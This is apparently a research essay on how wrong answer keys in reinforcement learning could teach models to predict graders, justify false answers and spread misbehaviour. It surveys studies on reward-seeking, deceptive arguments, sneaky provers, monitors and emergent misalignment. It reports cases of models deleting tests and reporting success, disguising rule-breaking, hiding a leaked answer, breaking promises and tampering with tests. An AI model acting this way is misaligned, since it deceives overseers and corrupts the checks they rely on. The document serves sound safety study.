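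On the 950 problems with correct keys, predicting the key and telling the truth give the same answer, so training directly favours neither. Only the other 50 directly favour predicting the key. If a quarter of the attempts at each of these match the false answer, each matching attempt has an advantage of 1.73, which comes to only 0.09 when spread over the thousand problems. This pressure is weak, and training on the 950 counteracts it by strengthening the correct method, which carries over to the 50.

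Bad predictions also cost reward, because a model that expects an error where the key is sound will give a false answer and miss. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries, *h* the share of them that the model recognises, and *f* the share of sound entries that it mistakes for wrong ones. Predicting the key pays only if

hρ > f(1 − ρ)

If the model recognises every wrong entry, *f* must stay below 5.3% when 5% of entries are wrong, and below about 1% when 1% are wrong. So a rare error with a vague pattern is probably not worth predicting.

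The pressure to predict the key grows as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt. If it always solves 800 of the 950 problems with correct keyed answers, only 150 of them are left that it solves on some attempts but not others. The 50 problems with wrong keyed answers could then make up a quarter of the problems it learns from.

A model also has to predict the key in some attempts before training can strengthen that behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much extra reward they earn. In its formula, reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. For a single wrong entry in the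 key, the standard deviation is 0.43 if a quarter of the attempts match it, 0.10 if 1% do, and zero if none do.

Finally, a model can't deliberately depart from the truth unless it can work out the right answer. A model that usually leaves out the overlap will reach 53 by its own mistake, whether or not it has learned to predict the key. This objection is serious for the small models in most published experiments on wrong keys, but much weaker for frontier models, which can solve most of the problems that a careless author would get wrong.

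### Strong models with weaker teachers

If capable models tended to predict their labellers, a strong model trained on a weak model's labels should end up repeating the weak model's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In one pairing, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) ÷ (ceiling − labeller)

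where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when trained on true labels. If the labeller scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks, but only about a tenth when the task was to judge which chatbot response people would prefer.

Larger students also agreed with the labeller's errors less often than smaller students did. This counts against the argument that models learn to predict the key, since a larger model should be better at learning a labeller's habits. But answer keys contain human errors, and the researchers warned that future models may find these easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because human errors are common in the text models first train on.

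Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explained the gains in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that

student's error ≤ labeller's error − student's disagreement with the labels

A student model can be more accurate than its teacher only if it departs from some of the teacher's labels, because fitting them perfectly means reproducing every error. Fine-tuning usually stops early enough to leave room for such departures, but RLVR repeats the same problems many times, which gives a model many more chances to fit the false entries in the key too.

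These students gave labels without written reasoning, and nothing in the task indicated when the labeller was likely to be wrong. Mallen and colleagues included such a signal in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Models can learn this kind of rule, which has the same form as giving 53 for the careless author's problems and the true count for everyone else's.

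Even when the models gave Bob's answers, probes that read their middle layers could usually recover the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts on a standard ranking score, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So learning a false answer for one context does not necessarily erase the true one. However, the cue was far plainer than anything in a typical key, and the models learned Bob's errors from examples rather than through rewards.

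### Changing what a model expects of its grader

A model that predicts the key should change its answer when its expectations about the key change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. A habit that happens to earn rewards, like adding the two counts whenever a question has a certain layout, does not qualify.

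The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The measure was

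grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

Users always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, so if a model adopted the grader's style, it wasn't because it assumed users would like that style too.

To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it was trained to please. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat its tests had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account.

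They then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader against users and developers more than earlier ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

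Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they brought honesty to mind. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

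This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader where the grader and the developer disagree. The setting is related to wrong keys but differs from them, because the expectations came from documents instead of rewards, and nobody isolated the effect of any false entries in o3's training. The same method could be used to test a flawed key. One copy of the model could read that a certain grader never subtracts overlaps while users want the true count, and the other copy could read the reverse. If the first answered 53 and the second 47, the difference would be due to their expectations of the grader. No one appears to have published this test.

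The o3 result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. RLVR alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce it.

Varied training could be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team proposes using these measurements to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

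If more varied training favours reward-seeking, the objection from rare errors is weaker. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 collections of problems, and each answer key has its own peculiar error. A habit that fits one error earns extra reward in only one collection, while a habit of predicting the key's answer earns it in all 20. By the same reasoning, training on a single maths collection with one careless author should mostly produce a narrow habit that fits that author's errors.

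Real models may do something messier than predicting either the key or the truth. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models pursue something like the appearance of success, and that much of their behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that do well in training. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise argues that motivations close to the desire for reward are at least as plausible as that desire itself. A model might therefore match many of a key's errors through a collection of narrow habits, without any general aim of matching the key.

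### Awareness of graders that the model does not write down

A model that predicted a wrong key might never say so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two training episodes in which the model's internal activity seemed to concern a grader that its text never mentioned. The main evidence comes from an activation verbaliser, which turns internal activity into short written descriptions.

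In one episode, the instructions forbade macros, a kind of automated script. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The tool described the activity at that point as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file. It wrote that "removing a file is different" from modifying one and that the file was redundant, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The instructions had said that most of the reward came from passing the tests, but the model never wrote about grading. According to the tool, it was considering a grader in about 10% of the text, including whether deleting tests would reduce its reward.

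Neither episode involved a false answer key. In the first, the model apparently catered to a checker it had imagined. The second comes close to a rationalisation, because the model wrote down an excuse but not its concern about grading. However, Anthropic did not test whether that concern influenced the model's actions, so the excuse may have been the real reason. A second method of reading the model's activity found a pattern linked to knowingly breaking rules but none linked to awareness of a grader. Anthropic attributes the absence of the second pattern to the method's limits. Anthropic also calls the phenomenon rare.

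Anthropic tested whether a related kind of awareness affects behaviour by taking an early version of the model and suppressing internal patterns associated with being tested or monitored. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more with harmful requests. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on a sense of being watched, which is different from a sense of being marked against a key.

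Højmark and colleagues summarise more relevant evidence from other Anthropic models. A monitor found signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes from Claude Opus 4.8's training. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When researchers pushed its internal activity away from the representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Part of its reward had apparently depended on modelling the grader, although interfering with a model's internals can also make it worse at its tasks in general.

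## Whether the justifications convince people and monitors

The fifth premise is that the arguments convince readers. An argument can do this even if training never rewarded it for being convincing. "33 + 20 = 53" is plausible to a hurried reader because forgetting to subtract the overlap is a common mistake. An argument is persuasive in a stronger sense if training shaped it to win acceptance, so that the model uses its wording because similar wording scored well with a grader. One way to tell the difference is to change the reward. If convincing explanations appear when training uses a grader that reads them, but not when it uses a checker that reads only the final answer, the grading probably produced them.

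### When a grader reads the explanation

A checker that checks only the final answer doesn't reward persuasive justifications. If all eight attempts at the counting problem give 53, matching the incorrect key, each attempt has an advantage of zero, however persuasive its justification.

If a grader also reads the explanations and gives a bonus of 0.1 points to the two it finds most convincing, the mean reward becomes 1.025 and the standard deviation 0.0433. Those two attempts then get an advantage of (1.1 − 1.025) ÷ 0.0433 = 1.73, as large as the advantage that 53 had when only two attempts in eight reached it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so once the answers agree, even a slight preference for better-sounding explanations becomes the whole training signal.

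Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually grades the whole response. People rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains on those predictions. The best-known study of whether this teaches models to mislead people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This is a different Wen from the one who argued that RLVR favours correct reasoning.)

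The study used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

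They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had the story and three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted a wrong output on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
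| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The reading model also made up evidence before training, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or noticed that an argument switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and one passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

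### The dispute over the training setup

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, although the stories average about 5,000. The shortened story usually lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. Because neither the reading model nor the reward models usually had enough information to identify the right answer, the reading model could raise its reward mainly by making its argument sound better. When the researchers reran the original training, the model answered nearly every question with the same letter.

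The critics then supplied the full stories, switched to a model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Shortening the stories therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the older model or its prompting may also have contributed. The critics tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

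The first author replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. He had withheld the story from the reward model that rated arguments so that it would imitate people with too little time to check a long text. He stood by the claim that the deception was unintended. The critics objected that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work he cited had other help in checking an argument.

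The human results still show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. However, the reading experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. They are better evidence about training with a grader that cannot check the answer and so rewards an argument for how it sounds.

Wen and colleagues also ran the comparison most relevant to RLVR, in which they rewarded the model only for correct answers, whatever its arguments. Its accuracy on the reading questions rose, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. The shortened stories presumably affected this run too, so they don't explain why its arguments were less convincing than those of the models trained on ratings. The answer key was correct here, but a checker with a wrong key would also score only the answers.

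### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained a model to mislead. A large model, the prover, solved school maths problems in one of two roles. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest solutions, so the prover had to find subtler mistakes.

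Early sneaky solutions were often nonsense. A later one was for a problem about how many gallons of paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that error.

In a pilot, ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected this result. The pilot shows that a model can learn to hide a mistake when it is rewarded for doing so, but the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

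A wrong answer key could create the same reward by accident. Suppose a developer rewards solutions that match the key and also convince a verifier. When the key is correct, the model is rewarded for playing the helpful role. On the counting problem, where the key wrongly lists 53, the model earns the most by arguing convincingly for a false answer, which is the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues assumed their keys were essentially sound, so they did not test this case.

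They also trained a model only to reach correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. In a larger study, 75 people with up to 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from before training. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make errors harder for readers to catch without teaching the model to persuade, because its solutions become hard to follow.

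### Model judges and the wrong key

Models now do much of this grading, and some of them are given the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked models to grade by the reference. On science questions with a plausible false reference, GPT-5's verdicts followed the reference 98.1% of the time and GPT-4o's 77.1%. GPT-4o often rejected responses that matched the false reference because they conflicted with what it had learned.

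Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure because the judge's task was to follow the reference. If the reference were wrong, the same failure would help the judge grade correctly. A judge like GPT-5 would probably accept 53 because the key lists it, and the argument would make little difference.

Without a key, the judge has to rely on its own ability. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Labels* that model judges struggle with questions they cannot answer themselves, and that a correct reference written by a person helps them. A judge without a reference is therefore easiest to mislead on questions it cannot answer itself.

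Flattery and appeals to authority seem to matter less than a fluent solution. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write maths solutions with deliberate mistakes, then added phrases such as a claim that an expert had checked the work. These phrases raised the scores from 14 model judges by at most 8% on average. But even without them, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the wrong solutions 2.6 to 3.6 points out of 5, depending on the benchmark. Some of that score may be fair credit for correct steps, and these judges are much weaker than current ones.

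The solutions in that experiment were not trained to please the judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges on open-ended requests with no answer key. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, the trained model learned to exploit it, but a stronger judge increasingly marked the results down. When the judge reasoned first, a small Llama model learned a misleading style of response that also earned high scores from stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, which had played no direct part in the training.

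Monitors that look for cheating can also miss bad answers that sound convincing. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes testing the company's training monitor on realistic ways of earning undeserved reward. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to flag a severe problem. The ones it did not reliably detect included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. The small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments also approved harmful responses after reading the model's justifications.

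### When the reward sees the reasoning

Developers often try to hide a model's private reasoning from the grader so that training doesn't reward the reasoning for looking good. A grader that reads the reasoning might mark down an admission such as "this author usually forgets the overlap, so I'll answer 53", and training would then favour attempts that omit the admission or replace it with an argument about the word "or".

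Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) reports this kind of exposure in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's risk report confirms the figure for reinforcement learning. A technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning, and in some cases that code included models that predict human preferences. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and technical problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6, the model that kept writing 48 in the triangle problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

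Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The reward code could see the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but that figure doesn't show how often the reasoning changed the reward. Redwood Research argues that the error makes the model's reasoning less trustworthy evidence of its intentions, but guesses that such accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspects that the models do not sharply separate reasoning from output, so rewarding presentable output also makes the reasoning more presentable. If so, grading only the visible explanation of 53 could still affect the model's private reasoning.

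Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that accidentally saw the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and presented it so that it would not look suspiciously exact. At the time, the model showed internal activity linked to rationalisation and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

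The leaked answer was correct, so a wrong key did not cause this behaviour. The model wrote in its reasoning about how to avoid looking suspicious, so its work clearly wasn't plausible just by luck. A monitor with access to that reasoning could have caught what a reader of the submitted answer would miss.

### Who would accept 53

The answer would get past some readers whatever argument came with it.

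| Reader | Likely verdict on 53 | How much the argument matters |
|---|---|---|
| A simple checker with the wrong key | Accepts | Not at all |
| A strong model judge with the wrong key | Usually accepts | Little |
| A strong model judge without a key | Rejects | Little, because it can count for itself |
| A teacher who recounts | Rejects | Little |
| A hurried reader who cannot solve the problem | May accept | A great deal |

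A reviewer who sees that the key has marked 53 correct before judging the answer is also at risk of accepting it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a machine's assessment before forming their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Similarly, a teacher who would have rejected 53 on an unmarked script might accept it if it were already marked correct.

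A reader who doubts the argument can test it on a smaller problem. Seven numbers from 1 to 15 are divisible by 3 or 5 (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15), but counting 15 twice, as the argument does, gives eight. The error is even plainer for the whole numbers from 1 to 10 that are divisible by 1 or 2, where the same method gives 10 + 5 = 15, although there are only ten numbers in the range. Neither check requires the reader to decide what "or" means.

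These checks would expose both an honest mistake and a rationalisation, since both give the wrong count. They work because anyone can list the numbers. A reader of a long proof or a medical recommendation may have no small case to try, and may lack the expertise to find the one false step.

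## Whether the habit spreads to problems with correct keys

The fourth premise is that what a model learns from wrong keys carries over to problems with correct keys. A model rewarded for answering 53 might stop subtracting overlaps in other counting problems. It might become more willing to argue for whatever answer it expects a grader to accept, in chemistry as well as counting. Or it might start to misbehave in ways unrelated to exam questions, such as lying or giving dangerous advice. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on errors that researchers introduced on purpose.

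### A wrong method on new problems

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, taught models algebra mistakes that pupils make, such as multiplying only the last term in a bracket, so that 3(x + 2) becomes x + 6. They first trained three small models to solve at least 90% of linear equations correctly, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions that all contained the same mistake. The models learned the mistake but also got worse at equations where it did not apply. Adding correct solutions, in some runs only one for every four faulty ones, largely restored accuracy on those equations, though the models still made the mistake where it applied.

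An ordinary answer key has a far higher proportion of correct entries than that, so a model that learns a wrong method from one should mostly use it on the kind of problem where it learned it.

Models trained on final answers without the worked steps reproduced the intended wrong answers less than 30% of the time, even after as many as 1,600 examples. Fine-tuning on only the answer 53 should therefore teach a model little about overlaps. RLVR doesn't supply worked solutions either, but it reinforces the steps the model writes, so it is probably closer to training with steps.

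Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed that RLVR can spread a bad method, although their errors were in the checker and not the key. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model began to write Python code and make up the output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and its working stayed mostly correct, so accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

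Gupta and Joshi call an error like this exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The "python" loophole earned reward on every problem, whereas a wrong key rewards a false answer only on its own problem. The overall error rate also predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, led only to a plateau. Presumably the one-sided errors taught the model to miss in a consistent direction.

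Scattered errors are less likely to teach a method. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models stayed accurate when random values replaced up to 80% of the answers in their newest training data. The models' own errors did more harm than random ones at a similar accuracy.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it split between the two, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size generally showed no preference for the correct solution, although one rule of a different design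 was an exception.

### Reasoning that correct answers let through

A habit of working out what the grader will accept is harder to contain, because it loses no reward when the key is correct. An experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that training on such reasoning can spread the habit even when every final answer in the training data is right. Researchers gave the model programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so it could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case, and it did so in 28% of its solutions. They then discarded the cheating solutions, removed the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest solutions, including their reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. It cheated less when the researchers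 left the instruction in place during training.

Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one solution, for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, the model considered a workaround for a faulty test, then wrote the function correctly. This solution would pass a check of the final code, and training would then reinforce the thought of a workaround too.

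One reader of the published write-up doubted that the model used to screen the solutions had caught every cheat. The researchers replied that they had read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three cheats that the screening had missed. Another reader suspected that the screening had favoured problems that were hard to cheat on, where a solution that discussed cheating without doing it might still reflect an inclination to cheat. The researchers replied that they had chosen from ten attempts per problem, so they often had an honest solution even to problems that invited cheating.

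Others found the result unsurprising, since training on text written under an instruction is known to build the instruction's effects into a model. Several wanted to see a model trained on the code without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not done it, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the habit. The same solutions raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

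The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. It depended on using one prompt to produce the solutions and a different one in training, and ordinary RLVR doesn't have that mismatch. A model in RLVR would have to start thinking about the key without being told to.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked cheating from fine-tuning into RLVR. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the file that tested the result. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these passed only because o4-mini had tampered with the test or the problem without being asked to.

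Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them, but after fine-tuning and RLVR it cheated in 96% of its solutions. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, it hardly cheated. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even with the examples included.

The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38%. There, the models copied expected outputs into their programs instead of disabling the tests. This is good evidence that fine-tuning and RLVR together can spread a readiness to exploit tests. However, tampering could earn the reward on every training problem, and it didn't require the model to argue for a false answer. No published experiment appears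 to show that training on wrong keys with either method makes a model rationalise on problems with correct keys.

### Wrong answers and broader misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with wrong answers to ordinary questions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They also had it write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

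They then tested the copies on 44 prompts unrelated to the training. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers led to a similar degree of misalignment in all eight subjects, and training on correct answers did not cause it.

Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found the reverse when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths. The model behaved deceptively in 24.0% of test scenarios after training on correct solutions, 24.3% after subtle errors and 31.1% after severe ones. Errors that survive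 in an answer key are more likely to be subtle, so the 24.3% figure is more relevant. Training on wrong maths also lowered the model's score for stating facts honestly under pressure from 56.9 to 34.3, but it had the opposite effect on a test of disinformation.

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code, and misaligned replies became more common as training went on. The effect was much stronger in a version of the model without safety training. The model sometimes adopted a different persona in its reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

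The researchers also found an internal feature in GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona", and could make the model more or less misaligned by strengthening or suppressing it. They suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. But their grader for o3-mini rewarded inaccuracy on every question, whereas a real answer key rewards correct answers on most questions.

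Small rates of misalignment need careful comparison. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, compared with a published rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) detected emergent misalignment in only five or six of 23 tests after correcting for the number of tests, though the effect was more severe in larger models.

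### How much bad data it takes

Several experiments mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used GPT-4o and wrong answers from four fields. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) diluted insecure code with helpful conversations.

| Study | Bad examples | Share at which an effect appeared | Effect |
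|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical answers | 1% | Less honesty under pressure |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Cheating solutions | 1.2% | Cheating after later RLVR |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | 5% | Misaligned replies to prompts resembling the training data |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Misaligned replies to unrelated prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% | Misaligned replies to unrelated prompts |
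| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health and law | Over 75% | Less ethical replies |

Ouyang and colleagues found no such effect from wrong code, whatever share of the data was wrong. In their discussion, they warn of a steep rise in misaligned replies when 10–25% of the data is wrong, but their results show no significant effect on ethics in that range.

The 1% result is for Qwen2.5-7B, whose honesty score fell by 25%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8%. On a separate deception test, Llama behaved deceptively less often after training with 5% wrong data (21.1%) than after training with none (25.7%), so small differences at low error rates may be noise. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9% with no wrong data to 22.8% at 2% and 25.0% at 5%.

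Standard tests can miss the effects of small amounts of bad data. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before they detected any misalignment in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained both fish and a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned replies to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip.

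This fits the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that such models misbehave more on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. The average correlation between misbehaviour and distance from that data was −0.73. Errors from one recognisable source in an answer key might likewise affect behaviour mainly on questions that resemble that source. Which bad examples the data contains also matters, not just their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples could lower misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were chosen.

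### Accidental mistakes

Most of these examples were deliberately wrong or harmful. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that people had unintentionally got wrong, including 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. Once they excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1%. The toxic persona feature was not very active, and fine-tuning on human data without such errors had similar effects.

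This is the most relevant test for answer keys, because it used natural mistakes at a far higher concentration than an ordinary key would contain. It is not conclusive, because the models that remained coherent may have learned little from the data. Incoherence could appear after just five to ten training steps. But the result fits the idea that training strengthens particular characters, since writing "33 + 20 = 53" suggests a careless author rather than the malicious or sarcastic one who would tell someone never to see a doctor.

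Learning to cheat on programming tests has a larger but still limited effect. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but was more likely than an honest version to pretend it had used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks.

Golechha and colleagues also found inconsistent effects in the models they trained to exploit loopholes. Most misalignment scores were low, but one version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of trials of a test designed to tempt it. Those models had learned to get around the tests used in training, which a model does not need to do to match an incorrect answer of 53. Ordinary wrong keys should therefore resemble the human maths mistakes more than they resemble these cases.

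## What reduces the harm, and how well it works

Correcting a false entry before training starts is the surest remedy. Training then no longer rewards the responses that the entry would have, from a memorised 53 to an argument about the word "or". In their survey of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi list re-checking the answers as the only remedy that has worked against wrong references. Other methods leave the entry in place and try to limit its effect, and most studies of them measure only accuracy.

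### Correcting the key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a procedure that could repair an answer key at scale. Zhu and Kang built it to remove correct answers from a key that was meant to be wrong. A developer repairing a key would instead keep the entries that match GPT-5 Pro's list of valid answers, after the same checks by software, a second model and people. If people found mistakes in the second model's verdicts, the developer would revise that model's instructions, as Zhu and Kang did.

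On the counting problem, the list would contain 47 but not 53, the answer in the key, so the developer would replace the entry or drop it.

Mistakes do more harm in a repair. When Zhu and Kang's list wrongly included an answer, they lost only one entry from a large set, but a repair would approve a false answer. Their last sample of 100 verdicts contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. That bound is too loose to guarantee an improvement in a key with only 1% false entries. GPT-5 Pro also saw the original keyed answer while compiling its list, which in a repair could bias it towards accepting the error.

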